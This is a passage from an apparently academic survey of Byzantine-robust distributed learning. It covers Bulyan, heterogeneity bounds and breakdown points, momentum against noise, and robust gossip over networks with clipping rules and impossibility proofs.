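A limit on total distance can still allow a very large error in one coordinate. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) presents an attack that exploits this weakness. Suppose a model has a million parameters and the noise in each coordinate of an honest update is about 0.001. The noise vector then has a length of about 1, so two honest updates are typically about 1.41 apart.

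A Byzantine worker sends the honest average with 1 added to a single coordinate. This update's distance from a typical honest update is also about 1.41, so a filter that uses distances cannot distinguish it from an honest one. Yet the change is 1,000 times the usual noise in that coordinate. In general, the worker can shift one coordinate by about √d times the honest noise there without being detected by such a filter. The worker does not need to see the other updates, because it can estimate the honest average from its own data.

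In an experiment on handwritten digits, 27 of 57 workers carried out the attack for 50 rounds and then stopped. Models trained with Krum or the medoid were still ineffective 950 rounds later. Models trained with minimum-diameter averaging recovered, but El Mhamdi and colleagues tested that method with only 11 workers.

Bulyan adds a check on each coordinate to a rule such as Krum. The server first applies the rule repeatedly, each time moving the chosen update to a list, until the list contains n − 2f updates. For every coordinate, it then takes the median of the listed values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it. Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so it tolerates at most 24 faulty workers out of 100, compared with 49 for the median alone. With n = 39 and f = 9, the server lists 21 updates and averages only three values in each coordinate.

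El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that Bulyan reduces the possible error in each coordinate to the order of σ/√d, where σ is the length of the honest noise over all coordinates. Dividing by √d assumes that the noise is spread evenly across coordinates. Their proof also assumes that every value Bulyan keeps lies between two honest ones, which is not always true. Suppose f = 2 and the listed values in one coordinate are 3, 4, 100, 101 and 102 from honest workers and −90 and −91 from Byzantine workers. The median is 4, and the three values closest to it are 4, 3 and −90. Their average is about −28, which is outside the honest range.

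Bulyan limits the error in each coordinate but does not strictly keep the output in the box. The median lies in the honest range, and the list contains enough honest values that no surviving value can be farther from the median than the width of that range.

In experiments with 39 workers, nine of them Byzantine, Bulyan matched the accuracy of averaging only the honest updates on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. On the digits, Krum and the medoid failed with a large step size. A smaller step size let them withstand the attack but slowed training.

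Later results make Bulyan's extra workers harder to justify. Allouah and colleagues proved bounds for the trimmed mean and the median that apply to each coordinate separately, so these simpler rules also prevent a √d error in one coordinate, and they need only n > 2f. Controlling each coordinate also doesn't prevent small errors from adding up. A shift of 0.001 in each of a million coordinates moves the output by a distance of 1.

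Bulyan's convergence guarantee also depends on the noise being small. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives Bulyan the same condition as Krum. For n = 39 and f = 9, the true gradient must be at least 18 times as long as the typical noise in an honest update. This condition gets harder to meet as training nears a minimum, because the gradient shrinks but the noise may not.

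## Unequal data and noisy gradients

The robustness coefficient κ limits the error in a single round relative to the variance of the honest updates. This error recurs in every round and does the most harm near the end of training. At the minimum of the honest average loss, the average gradient is zero, but workers with different data still have gradients that point in different directions. An error that is small compared with this spread can exceed the average gradient, and the model then stops improving before it reaches the minimum. The error that remains however long training runs is called the error floor.

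Noise in gradient estimates also contributes to the error floor. A server can remove this contribution by averaging over many rounds, but averaging does not remove the contribution from differences in workers' data.

### How far honest gradients can differ

To limit how far honest workers can differ, Allouah and colleagues use (G, B) heterogeneity, which requires that for every model x

(1/|H|) · Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(x) − ∇L(x)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇L(x)‖², summed over the workers i in H.

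Here L is the average loss over the honest workers, and ∇ is the gradient. The left side is the variance of the honest workers' gradients. The right side bounds this variance by a constant G² plus a term that grows with the size of the average gradient.

Most earlier analyses used G alone, which is equivalent to setting B = 0. This is enough if the losses have the same shape but different minima. For example, two honest workers with the losses ½(x − 1)² and ½(x + 1)² have the gradients x − 1 and x + 1. The variance of these gradients is 1 at every x, so G² = 1.

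A bound that uses only G can fail even for least squares, one of the simplest learning tasks. In an example from Allouah and colleagues, two honest workers fit a line through the origin with slope x. The first worker has one data point with input 1 and output 0, so its loss is ½x². The second has one with input 0 and output 1. The line always predicts 0 at input 0, so this worker's loss is ½ for every x. The two gradients are x and 0, and their variance, x²/4, exceeds any fixed G² once x is large enough. The average gradient is x/2, whose square is also x²/4, so the bound that includes B holds with equality when G = 0 and B = 1.

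Roughly, G measures how much honest workers disagree about where the minimum lies, and B measures how much their losses differ in steepness. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues prove that the condition always holds if G² is twice the average squared length of the honest gradients at the minimum and B² is 2M/μ − 1, where M is the greatest curvature of any honest loss and μ is the smallest curvature of the average honest loss. This formula can give a larger B² than needed. In the two-worker example it gives 3, although 1 is enough.

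### Why an honest majority may not be enough

Suppose a third worker with the loss ½(x − 1,000)² joins the pair, and the method must withstand one Byzantine worker. If the third worker is Byzantine, the honest workers are the original pair and the right answer is 0. If the first worker is Byzantine, the honest workers are the second and third. They also satisfy the condition with G = 0 and B = 1, but their average loss is smallest at 1,000.

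Any output is therefore at least 500 away from one of the two answers, and replacing 1,000 with a larger number can make the error arbitrarily large. Two of the three workers are honest, but the data of one honest worker contain no information about the slope, which leaves one informative honest worker and one Byzantine worker.

The same thing happens on a larger scale if f honest workers have steep losses and the other n − 2f have flat ones. The variance of the honest gradients is then (n − 2f)/f times the square of their average. The heterogeneity condition permits this if B² ≥ (n − 2f)/f, which is the same as

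f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²).

Allouah and colleagues prove that no method can give a finite guarantee at or beyond this breakdown point. Their proof uses nearly flat losses and moves the two candidate minima further apart as those losses flatten. If B² = 2, the breakdown point is a quarter of the workers. With 20 workers, ten could have flat losses, five could have steep losses with a minimum at 0, and five could have steep losses with a minimum at 1,000.

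The usual limit of one half on the share of faulty workers applies only when B = 0. Karimireddy and colleagues had already assumed, for one of their guarantees, that this share is at most of order 1/B², and the newer theorem shows why some assumption of this kind is necessary.

### The floor below the breakdown point

With fewer faulty workers, a guarantee is possible but an error floor remains. Allouah and colleagues prove that the squared gradient of the honest average loss cannot be guaranteed to fall below one quarter of

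fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f).

The excess loss has a floor of 1/(8μ) times the same expression. For n = 20, f = 3, B² = 2 and G² = 1, the expression is 3/(20 − 12) = 0.375. The table shows how the expression, without either constant, rises with f when n = 20 and G² = 1.

| Faults to withstand (f) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B² = 0 | 0.056 | 0.125 | 0.214 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| B² = 2 | 0.063 | 0.167 | 0.375 | 1 | no finite limit |

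With more workers, f/n can come closer to a quarter. For 2,000 workers and f = 499, the expression is about 125.

The proof for f = 3 again divides the workers into three groups, this time with no completely flat losses. With μ = 1, the losses are

- 1.5(x − 1.157)² for three workers,
- (2/7)x² for fourteen workers,
- 1.5x² for three workers.

If the last three workers are Byzantine, the honest average loss has its minimum at 0.612. If the first three are Byzantine, the minimum is at 0. Both sets of honest workers satisfy the heterogeneity condition with G² = 1 and B² = 2. The best compromise is the midpoint, 0.306 from each minimum, where the squared gradient is 0.094, a quarter of the squared distance between the minima (0.375). A randomised method has at least this squared gradient on average in one of the two scenarios.

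As in the earlier proofs, the Byzantine workers follow the protocol with an invented loss, so a record of who sent what does not help the server. Karimireddy and colleagues' earlier bound uses the same idea, but with losses that all have the same steepness, so its floor is of order fG²/n and does not include the effect of B.

### From one round's error to a floor

A short calculation shows how close an ordinary method can come to this limit. In each round, the squared error of a rule with coefficient κ is at most κ times the variance of the honest gradients, and therefore at most

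κG² + κB² · ‖∇L(x)‖².

If the step size is small enough, the honest average loss falls in every round in which the error is shorter than the gradient. When κB² < 1, this is certain as long as

‖∇L(x)‖² > κG²/(1 − κB²).

The rule's floor can be no higher than the right side. Allouah and colleagues prove this bound for the squared gradient averaged over a long run.

The smallest possible κ is f/(n − 2f). With that value, the condition κB² < 1 becomes fB² < n − 2f, or f/n < 1/(2 + B²), which gives the same breakdown point as before. The floor becomes fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f), only four times the proven lower bound. If G = 0 and f/n is below the breakdown point, the floor is zero, because every honest gradient is zero at the minimum.

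Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule that reaches the smallest κ. A higher κ raises the floor and reduces the number of faulty workers that the guarantee covers. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) gives a κ of 2f/(n − 3f) for a rule that limits how much distant updates can affect the result. With this κ, for n = 20 and B² = 2, the guarantee covers at most two faulty workers, whereas the breakdown point would allow four.

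The guaranteed speed also falls as κB² approaches 1. For losses with a minimum curvature, the bound on the number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/(1 − κB²). With f = 3 and the smallest κ, the bound is 1.75 times as high as with B = 0. Allouah and colleagues observed a slowdown in experiments, but it is an open question whether every method must slow down.

Another experiment tested where training breaks down. Ten honest workers, each with images of a single handwritten digit, trained a simple classifier alongside one to nine Byzantine workers that reversed the sign of their gradients. The server used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by Krum, the median, the trimmed mean or the geometric median. All four combinations failed when more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine.

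This result is consistent with a breakdown point below one half, but it does not establish the limit for all methods. The experiment used only one attack, and mixing has a lower guaranteed breakdown point than the theorem allows, so a better rule might have withstood the attack.

The formulas described the trend in the error better than its size. In a least-squares test with 20 honest workers, the measured loss and the theoretical bound rose similarly as the researchers added Byzantine workers. But once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, the bound exceeded the loss at the start of training, so it no longer guaranteed that training would reduce the loss.

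### An unequal average that reaches the bound

The lower bound above applies to every method, but a rule with a larger κ might have a higher error floor. Ruan and colleagues set out to prove that the floor can be of order κG²/(1 − κB²) for any κ, as long as κB² < 1. Their construction has two honest workers and no Byzantine ones, so the error comes from the aggregation rule itself.

The two losses are

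½(μ + δ)x² + εx and ½(μ − δ)x² − εx.

Their average is ½μx², which has its minimum at 0. The two gradients lie δx + ε above and below the average gradient, so a rule with coefficient κ may be off by √κ · (δx + ε) in every round. If the error always has the same sign, the server in effect minimises a different loss, and the model settles at

x = √κ · ε/(μ − √κ · δ).

With μ = G = B = 1 and κ = 1/4, the heterogeneity condition allows δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.866. The rule is a weighted average that gives the first worker a weight of 1/4 and the second 3/4. The model settles at 0.577, where the squared gradient is 1/3. This equals κG²/(1 − κB²), so the guarantee derived above is the best possible for a rule about which only κ is known.

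Ruan and colleagues instead use δ = √3 · Bμ/2 and ε = G/2. With these values, their proof gives a floor of κG²/(8(1 − ¾κB²)), which is weaker than the claim because it stays finite as κB² approaches 1. Using δ = √κ · B²μ and ε = G · √(1 − κB²) fixes this and gives a floor of exactly κG²/(1 − κB²).

The construction shows that a better guarantee for Krum or the trimmed mean would have to use some property of the rule besides its κ. It does not prove that either rule has such a high floor.

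Ruan and colleagues also ran a simulation with 20 honest workers and aggregation rules that made the largest error their κ allowed. The final error rose with both κ and B². The losses they used kept B² below 2.33, and the largest κ was 0.2, so κB² never exceeded 0.47. The simulation therefore did not test what happens near κB² = 1.

### Hiding in the noise

Honest workers' updates can differ even if they all have the same data, because each worker estimates its gradient from a random sample. The variance of that estimate is at most σ². Byzantine workers can pass off forged updates as the result of unlucky samples.

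Many methods cannot overcome this by training for longer. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* proves this for permutation-invariant methods. *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (2023) defines these as methods whose output stays the same when the gradients are shuffled among the workers differently in each round. According to Ruan and colleagues, such methods keep an error of order (f/n)σ².

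The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and MultiKrum are permutation invariant when they use only the current gradients. The limit also applies to a server that averages its own past outputs, since shuffling the gradients would not have changed those outputs.

An example with ten workers and f = 1 illustrates the problem. In every round, nine workers send x and one sends x − 10. Two explanations are possible:

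- Worker 10 is Byzantine and always sends x − 10. The honest workers all have the loss ½x², so the answer is 0.
- All ten workers are honest and share a data set of ten examples. Nine examples give the gradient x and one gives x − 10. In each round, the workers divide the examples among themselves at random. The true gradient is x − 1, so the answer is 1.

A permutation-invariant method receives the same list in both cases and must be off by at least 0.5 in one of them. The noise variance σ² in the second case is 9, so the squared error of 0.25 equals (f/n)σ²/(4(1 − f/n)), which is of order (f/n)σ². Dividing the examples keeps the number of low values at exactly one. If the workers sampled independently, that number would vary and the two cases would match only on average.

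Tracking which worker sent each low value distinguishes the two cases. After 100 rounds, worker 10 has sent 100 low values in the first case, whereas each worker has sent about ten in the second.

### What momentum removes

Momentum uses this information without requiring the server to store a history. Each worker keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends that instead of its latest gradient:

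mᵢ(new) = β · mᵢ(old) + (1 − β) · gᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the worker's latest gradient estimate, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly old gradients fade. If the model's parameters barely change and the noise is independent from round to round, the noise variance of the running average is σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β), which is σ²/19 for β = 0.9 and σ²/199 for β = 0.99.

In the example with ten workers, long running averages separate the two cases. If worker 10 is Byzantine, nine averages are close to x and one is close to x − 10. If all the workers are honest, all ten averages are close to x − 1. The median of the ten averages is almost the right answer in both cases.

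A third explanation is that worker 10 is honest and has the loss ½(x − 10)², while the other nine have the loss ½x². The average honest loss then has its minimum at x = 1. Worker 10 sends x − 10 in every round, as it would if it were Byzantine, so the running averages are also the same. Momentum removes differences that change randomly from round to round, but it does not remove a lasting difference in data.

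Ruan and colleagues' bounds reflect this. Without momentum, the squared gradient has a floor of order

κ(G² + σ²)/(1 − κB²).

With momentum, the σ² term shrinks to zero as training gets longer, and the floor is of order κG²/(1 − κB²). The server must reduce the step size as β rises, because a running average over more steps includes gradients from older versions of the model.

Their experiments separated the two effects by training a small network on handwritten digits with 17 workers and no attack. When the workers had similar data but computed each gradient from a single image, the robust rules did much worse without momentum than the plain average did with it. Adding momentum to the robust rules nearly closed the gap. When the workers had very different data and used 64 images per gradient, momentum made almost no difference, and the robust rules still did worse than the plain average.

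This gap is the loss from robustness when there is no attack, described earlier. For n = 20, B² = 2, G² = 1 and an aggregation rule set to tolerate three faults, the best guarantee based on κ improves only from 0.375 to 0.27 when no worker is Byzantine.

In further tests, four of the 17 workers were Byzantine, and the honest workers had both noisy gradients and very different data. Momentum reduced the error under all three attacks, but the robust rules still did worse than a plain average of the honest workers. A larger network trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

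The proven guarantee for momentum applies under much narrower conditions than these experiments tested. It requires κB² < 1/56, whereas the analysis without momentum allows values close to 1. If B² = 2, even a rule with the smallest possible κ would need more than 114 workers in total for each faulty one. The guarantee would cover the experiment with four Byzantine workers out of 17 only if B² were below 0.04. When B = 0, the proven upper bound on the floor is 56κG², compared with κG² for exact gradients without momentum. Ruan and colleagues note that other parameter choices would improve the constants, so their size comes more from the proof than from the method.

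The noise floor may also be small in practice. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* combines worker momentum with centred clipping, which shortens updates that lie far from a reference point. This combination did better than every other method in the paper's tests, but in one test clipping reached good accuracy even without momentum.

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) applies the same remedy to Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts the update for each weight matrix so that its main directions all have the same strength. Each worker sends its momentum, and the server aggregates the momentum robustly before making the adjustment. The guarantee still has an error floor caused by differences between workers' data. In tests that included a language model with 38 million parameters, Muon did better under attack than ordinary gradient descent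 with the same kind of robust aggregation.

Their main analysis measures the honest spread by the average distance between two updates instead of the variance, which leads to a less favourable limit. Suppose 98 honest workers send 0, one honest worker sends 1 and a Byzantine worker sends 0. As before, a rule that withstands one fault must return 0. The honest average is 1/99 and the average distance between two honest updates is 2/99, so the error is half the spread, even though only 1% of the workers are Byzantine. κ compares the squared error with the variance, and that ratio is only about 0.01 here.

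### Reaching the same floor in fewer rounds

Better methods can still reduce the number of rounds. Gaucher and colleagues treat the output of a robust rule as a gradient whose squared error is at most κG² + κB²‖∇L(x)‖², as in the earlier calculation. Existing theorems about gradient descent with inexact gradients then apply directly. They show that plain gradient descent with exact honest gradients already reaches the lowest possible floor, up to a constant factor, if the share of faulty workers is small enough.

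The number of rounds depends on the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the honest workers' average loss. The number of rounds grows in proportion to this ratio for plain gradient descent, but only to its square root for accelerated methods, which use earlier steps to choose the next one. With a condition number of 100, accelerated methods need roughly a tenth as many rounds.

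The faster method is guaranteed to tolerate only a smaller share of faulty workers. The guarantee for plain descent requires κB² to be below 1, while the one for Gaucher and colleagues' accelerated method requires it to be below about 0.1 when the condition number is 100. In the worst case, B² is about as large as the condition number, so the tolerated share falls from the order of 1% to the order of 0.1%. Earlier accelerated methods tolerated even fewer faulty workers or had a higher floor. These conditions are sufficient for the proofs, but it remains unclear whether accelerated methods must tolerate fewer faulty workers than plain descent.

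When losses are similar, the server can also save rounds by using a stand-in for the honest average loss. It can compute this stand-in from its own small data set or obtain it from a worker it trusts. In each round, the server collects one robust gradient, uses it to correct the stand-in, and minimises the corrected loss without further communication. The number of rounds then depends on how much the curvature of the stand-in differs from that of the honest average, rather than on the full condition number.

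This can reduce the number of rounds by a factor of up to about √m if all honest workers draw m examples each from the same source. With 10,000 examples per worker, the factor is up to about 100, ignoring logarithmic terms. The server does more computing in each round and needs trusted data or a trusted worker. The order of the error floor does not change.

Gaucher and colleagues tested these methods by training a simple classifier on handwritten digits. Plain gradient descent was much slower than the alternatives, including in a run with 40 honest workers and one Byzantine worker. The method with a stand-in loss was about as robust as plain descent. Accelerating that method saved further rounds when the workers' data differed greatly, but it then tolerated far fewer Byzantine workers.

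## Training over a network without a server

With a trusted server, each worker sends only one message per round, but when workers exchange messages directly, a Byzantine worker can send different values to different neighbours. Agreement then requires more than two-thirds of the workers to be honest (n > 3f), whereas an honest majority is enough with a server. If each worker has only a few neighbours, the limit also depends on how well the honest workers are connected.

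### Why three workers cannot withstand one fault

Consider three workers, A, B and C, that each start with 0 or 1. The honest workers must all finish with the same value, and if they all start with the same value, they must finish with it. Fischer, Lynch and Merritt prove by contradiction in *Easy Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Consensus Problems* (1986) that no protocol achieves this with one Byzantine worker.

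They set up six machines, two for each worker's program, and connect them in a ring:

A₀ – B₀ – C₀ – A₁ – B₁ – C₁ – back to A₀.

Each machine starts with the value it is marked with, 0 or 1, and all six follow the protocol. Each machine's two neighbours run the other two programs, so it behaves as it would in a network of three.

Any two adjacent machines could also be the two honest workers in a real network of three, with the Byzantine worker imitating the rest of the ring. For A₀ and B₀, a Byzantine C would send A what C₁ sends and send B what C₀ sends. Every adjacent pair must therefore meet the protocol's requirements:

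- B₀ and C₀ both start with 0, so C₀ finishes with 0.
- A₁ and B₁ both start with 1, so A₁ finishes with 1.
- C₀ and A₁ are adjacent, so they must finish with the same value.

These three statements contradict each other, so the protocol cannot exist. If each machine stands for f workers instead of one, the same argument rules out n = 3f.

Four workers are enough to withstand one fault. To announce a value, worker 4 sends it to the other three. Each of them forwards what it received to the other two and takes the median of its three copies. If worker 4 is Byzantine, the other three are honest, so they hold the same three copies and find the same median. If worker 4 is honest, every honest receiver has at least two true copies, so its median is the true value. Once all four workers have announced their values this way, the honest ones hold identical lists and can each apply the same aggregation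 rule. Tolerating more faults requires more rounds of forwarding.

A reliable broadcast channel delivers the same message to everyone, so the workers directly receive identical lists. The proof by Fischer, Lynch and Merritt no longer works, because C cannot send A and B different messages. An honest majority (n ≥ 2f + 1) is enough, as it is with a server. Ten workers can withstand four faults with such a channel and three without it. Su and Vaidya's limit on how many honest workers are guaranteed to influence the result is the same with or without the channel.

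Digital signatures can replace the channel if messages arrive on time. To imitate the rest of the ring, C would have to pass on messages that the real A or B never sent, but it cannot forge their signatures. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed in 1982 that signed messages make reliable broadcast possible with any number of faulty workers. An aggregation rule still needs an honest majority to use the resulting list well.

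### How gossip spreads an average

Sending every update to every worker takes a lot of communication, and many networks lack the links to do it directly. In gossip, each worker keeps its own copy of the model and communicates only with its neighbours. In every round, it moves its copy a little towards theirs:

xᵢ(new) = xᵢ − η · Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ), summed over the neighbours j of worker i.

Here xᵢ is worker i's copy and η is the step size for communication. For example, let three workers in a line hold 0, 3 and 9, which average 4, and let η = 1/3. The first worker moves a third of the way towards its only neighbour and reaches 1. The middle worker moves down by 1 and up by 2, reaching 4, and the last worker moves to 7. The next round produces 2, 4 and 6. The average stays 4 because each link moves its two ends by equal amounts in opposite directions.

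To train a model, each worker takes a gradient step on its own data and then does one or more rounds of gossip. With no Byzantine workers, gossip brings all the copies of the model to their average. But one Byzantine neighbour can control a worker's copy as easily as it could control a plain average computed by a server, and later rounds spread the error through the network.

### Measuring how well a network is connected

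The speed of gossip depends on the network's layout. If two large groups of workers are connected by only one link, workers within each group quickly agree, but differences between the groups take a long time to disappear. Algebraic connectivity measures this kind of bottleneck.

The algebraic connectivity μ is the smallest ratio that can be produced by assigning each worker a number, with the numbers not all equal. The ratio is the sum of the squared differences across all the links, divided by the sum of the squared differences between each worker's number and the average. From here on, μ denotes connectivity, not curvature. For three workers in a line, the numbers −1, 0 and 1 give the smallest ratio. The squared differences across the two links add up to 1 + 1 = 2, and the squared differences from the average also add up to 2, so μ = 1.

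The same number, μ, can be computed from a matrix called the Laplacian, which has one row and one column per worker. Its diagonal lists how many neighbours each worker has. Elsewhere, it has −1 for each pair of linked workers and 0 for every other pair. An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix scales some nonzero vector while keeping it on the same line. The Laplacian's smallest eigenvalue is always 0, because multiplying the matrix by a vector of equal entries gives zero. Its second-smallest eigenvalue is μ. If μ is 0, the network is split into groups of workers with no links between them.

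Each round of gossip multiplies the most persistent disagreement by 1 − ημ. In the line of three workers, this factor is 2/3, so the distances from the average shrank from 3 to 2 in the second round.

μ can be low even when every worker has many neighbours. If two groups of 100 workers are fully linked internally but joined by only one link, every worker has at least 99 neighbours. Assigning 1 to each worker in one group and −1 to each worker in the other gives a ratio of 4/200, so μ is at most 0.02.

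### The limit on Byzantine neighbours

When some workers are Byzantine, the relevant μ is that of the network formed by the honest workers alone. Let b be the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest worker has. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) considers methods that always reduce the sum of the honest workers' squared distances from their starting average by at least some fixed percentage.

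If b ≥ μ/2, no method can guarantee this on every network with that μ and b. The result holds no matter how many honest neighbours each worker has.

The proof uses three groups of m workers. Every worker is linked to all the others in its own group and to k workers in each of the other two groups. One group is Byzantine, but the honest workers don't know which. Each honest worker has k Byzantine neighbours and m − 1 + k honest ones. The value of μ for the two honest groups can be found by assigning 1 to one group and −1 to the other. The mk links between them contribute 4mk, and the squared distances from the average add up to 2m, so the ratio is 2k. Gaucher and colleagues prove that no other assignment gives a smaller ratio. Therefore μ = 2k and b = k, which is half of μ.

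Now suppose the first group holds −5, the second holds 5, and both are honest. The Byzantine group behaves towards each of them like an honest group that holds the same value.

The first group cannot rule out that the second group is Byzantine. In that case, the honest workers would all hold −5 and already have no error, so the first group has to stay at −5. By the same reasoning, the second group has to stay at 5. The honest average is 0, but neither group can move towards it. This is essentially the same argument as for three workers, but it also rules out the weaker goal of getting closer to the average.

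The guarantee is impossible even with m = 100 and k = 1, when each honest worker has 100 honest neighbours and one Byzantine neighbour. Extra links within a group do not help, because the two honest groups have no more links with each other than each has with the Byzantine group.

In a complete network, where every pair of workers shares a link, μ equals the number of honest workers, |H|, and b equals the number of Byzantine workers, φ. The condition b < μ/2 then becomes |H| > 2φ, or n > 3φ, which is the one-third threshold again.

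A ring of ten honest workers has much weaker connectivity. Its μ is 2 − 2cos(36°), or about 0.38, so a guarantee based on μ requires each worker to have fewer than 0.19 Byzantine neighbours, which means none.

| Honest network | Honest neighbours per worker | μ | A guarantee requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten workers, all linked | 9 | 10 | b < 5 |
| Ten workers in a ring | 2 | 0.38 | b < 0.19 |
| Two groups of 13, each worker with eight links to the other group | 20 | 16 | b < 8 |
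| Two groups of 100 joined by one link | 99 or 100 | at most 0.02 | b < 0.01 |

Before training, the operator can calculate the connectivity of the whole network but not that of its honest part, because that depends on where the Byzantine workers are. Training may tolerate a given number of Byzantine workers if they are spread out but fail if the same number surround one worker or cut off a group.

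### Why a particular network may tolerate more

The theorem proves that whenever b is at least μ/2, some network with connectivity at least μ and at most b Byzantine neighbours fails, but not that every such network does. A method may still work on a particular network if its guarantee uses more information than μ and b.

If, for example, one Byzantine worker is added at the centre of the ring and linked to all ten honest workers, each honest worker has one Byzantine neighbour, more than five times the limit based on μ. Yet Dolev proved in 1982 that workers who know the layout can reach agreement if n > 3f and removing any 2f workers leaves the network connected. Both conditions hold here for f = 1.

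Two honest workers on opposite sides of the ring can send each other messages by three separate routes, one in each direction around the ring and one through the centre. A single Byzantine worker can corrupt at most one route, so the version that arrives by at least two routes is correct. The workers can then build a shared list of all 11 values and take the trimmed mean. Allouah and colleagues proved a bound that puts the trimmed mean's robustness coefficient κ at no more than 0.74 for n = 11 and f = 1, so the honest workers' total squared distance from their average falls by at least 26%.

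This requires the whole network to have only one Byzantine worker. If every honest worker had a different Byzantine neighbour, b would still be 1, but ten workers would be faulty and the majority vote would no longer be reliable. Relaying every value to everyone also takes much more communication than gossip.

### Clipping the longest differences

Gaucher and colleagues make gossip robust by limiting how far any neighbour can pull a worker. Their method requires a value for b. After each gradient step, every honest worker does the following:

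1. It sends its model to its neighbours and receives theirs.
2. It subtracts its own model from each one it received and measures the length of each difference.
3. It finds the 2b-th longest difference and uses its length as a threshold.
4. It shortens every longer difference to the threshold without changing its direction.
5. It adds up the differences and moves its model by η times the sum.

Suppose b = 1 and a worker holding 0 has four honest neighbours, which hold −1, 1, 2 and 3, and one Byzantine neighbour, which sends 1,000. The honest neighbours' differences from the worker add up to 5. The second-longest of all five differences is 3, so the worker shortens the 1,000 to 3. The sum is then 8, an error of 3.

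Trimming, which discards the b longest differences, would remove the 1,000 and return the correct sum, 5. But if the Byzantine neighbour sends −2.9 instead, trimming discards the honest 3 and keeps the forged value, so the sum is −0.9, an error of 5.9. Clipping shortens the 3 to 2.9 and gives a sum of 2, so its error is again 3.

Clipping limits the damage because at least 2b differences reach the threshold and at most b of them are forged. At least b honest differences are therefore as long as anything the Byzantine neighbours can contribute after clipping. From this, Gaucher and colleagues prove that each round of gossip multiplies the total squared distance from the starting average by at most

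1 − η(μ − 4b).

The method works if 4b < μ, so it tolerates half as many Byzantine neighbours as the general limit allows. In a complete network, fewer than one-fifth of the workers can be Byzantine, compared with one-third under the general limit. If the workers knew which neighbours were honest, they could choose a threshold that reaches the general limit. It is an open question whether a practical rule can do so.

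The guarantee for one round doesn't carry over to many, because each round may shift the honest average slightly and the next round's error is measured from the shifted average. For the two groups of 13 in the table, with b = 1 and the largest permitted η, one round leaves at most 52% of the initial squared error. After many rounds, the honest workers agree with one another, but the bound on their squared distance from the original average is about 2.8 times the initial variance. The paper does not prove that the drift can be this large.

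Several rounds of gossip between gradient steps can still help training, because they bring the honest models close together. With enough of them, and noise suppressed by momentum, the squared gradient has a floor of order

δG²/(γ(1 − δ)²), where δ = 4b/μ.

Here γ is μ divided by the largest eigenvalue of the honest network's Laplacian. As with a server, the floor disappears if the honest workers' gradients always agree (G = 0). It rises as b approaches μ/4 or as the network becomes less well connected.

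The largest safe η is 1 divided by the same largest eigenvalue, which no worker can calculate from its own links. Workers can avoid this problem by giving each link a weight of 1/(1 + d), where d is the larger of the neighbour counts at its two ends. They can then use η = 1/2, with b and μ calculated from the weighted links. A Byzantine worker may lie about how many neighbours it has, but it cannot raise the weight of its link to an honest worker above 1/(1 + h), where h is the honest worker's neighbour count.

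Late messages reduce the tolerance further. A worker cannot wait for every neighbour, because a Byzantine neighbour may never send a message. If the worker proceeds once at most b messages are missing, the proof requires 8b < μ. A refined version of the proof reduces the factor of 8 to about 6.8.

### What earlier gossip methods tolerate

ClippedGossip, which He, Karimireddy and Jaggi introduced in 2022, also shortens differences between a worker's model and those of its neighbours when they exceed a threshold. The threshold is larger when honest neighbours disagree more and smaller when Byzantine neighbours have more weight. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, object that calculating the threshold requires knowing which neighbours are honest. The experiments with ClippedGossip used a practical substitute that the proof does not cover.

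Even with the ideal threshold, the original guarantee for ClippedGossip requires roughly cb ≤ γμ for some large constant c. The extra factor γ makes this condition much stricter in sparse networks, since γ is 1 in a complete network but only about 0.1 in the ring of ten, and it shrinks as the ring grows. Gaucher and colleagues later removed this factor and proved that the ideal threshold works if 8b < μ.

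The same condition applies to trimming, which on a complete network matches a method called nearest-neighbour averaging. A method by Wu, Chen and Ling doesn't require knowing which workers are honest, but its guarantee weakens as the number of honest workers grows. The table shows how many Byzantine workers each guarantee allows in a complete network with 100 honest workers.

| Method | Condition | Byzantine workers allowed |
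|---|---|---|
| Limit for guarantees based on μ and b | 2b < μ | 49 |
| Clipping at the 2b-th longest difference | 4b < μ | 24 |
| Trimming the b longest differences | 8b < μ | 12 |
| ClippedGossip with its ideal threshold, newer analysis | 8b < μ | 12 |
| Wu, Chen and Ling | 8b√\|H\| ≤ μ | 1 |

These are sufficient conditions, so a method may tolerate more faults than its guarantee covers. Gaucher and colleagues tested this on two groups of 13 honest workers with μ = 16, giving each honest worker between one and 11 Byzantine neighbours. The guarantee for the new clipping rule covers up to three Byzantine neighbours, and the general limit excludes eight or more.

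Gaucher and colleagues also designed an attack on gossip. It finds the disagreement that gossip removes most slowly, which here is the difference between the two groups, and pushes the groups further apart. When the workers trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, this attack harmed trimming, the method by Wu, Chen and Ling, and ClippedGossip with a practical threshold more than two older attacks did. The new clipping rule was much more resilient. Each training experiment was run only once, so small differences between the methods are weak evidence.

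### Dropping suspicious links at random

Clipping reduces the effect of a forged message but still lets it through. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method that also cuts links to suspicious neighbours at random. It combines this with gradient tracking, in which each worker exchanges gradients as well as models with its neighbours.

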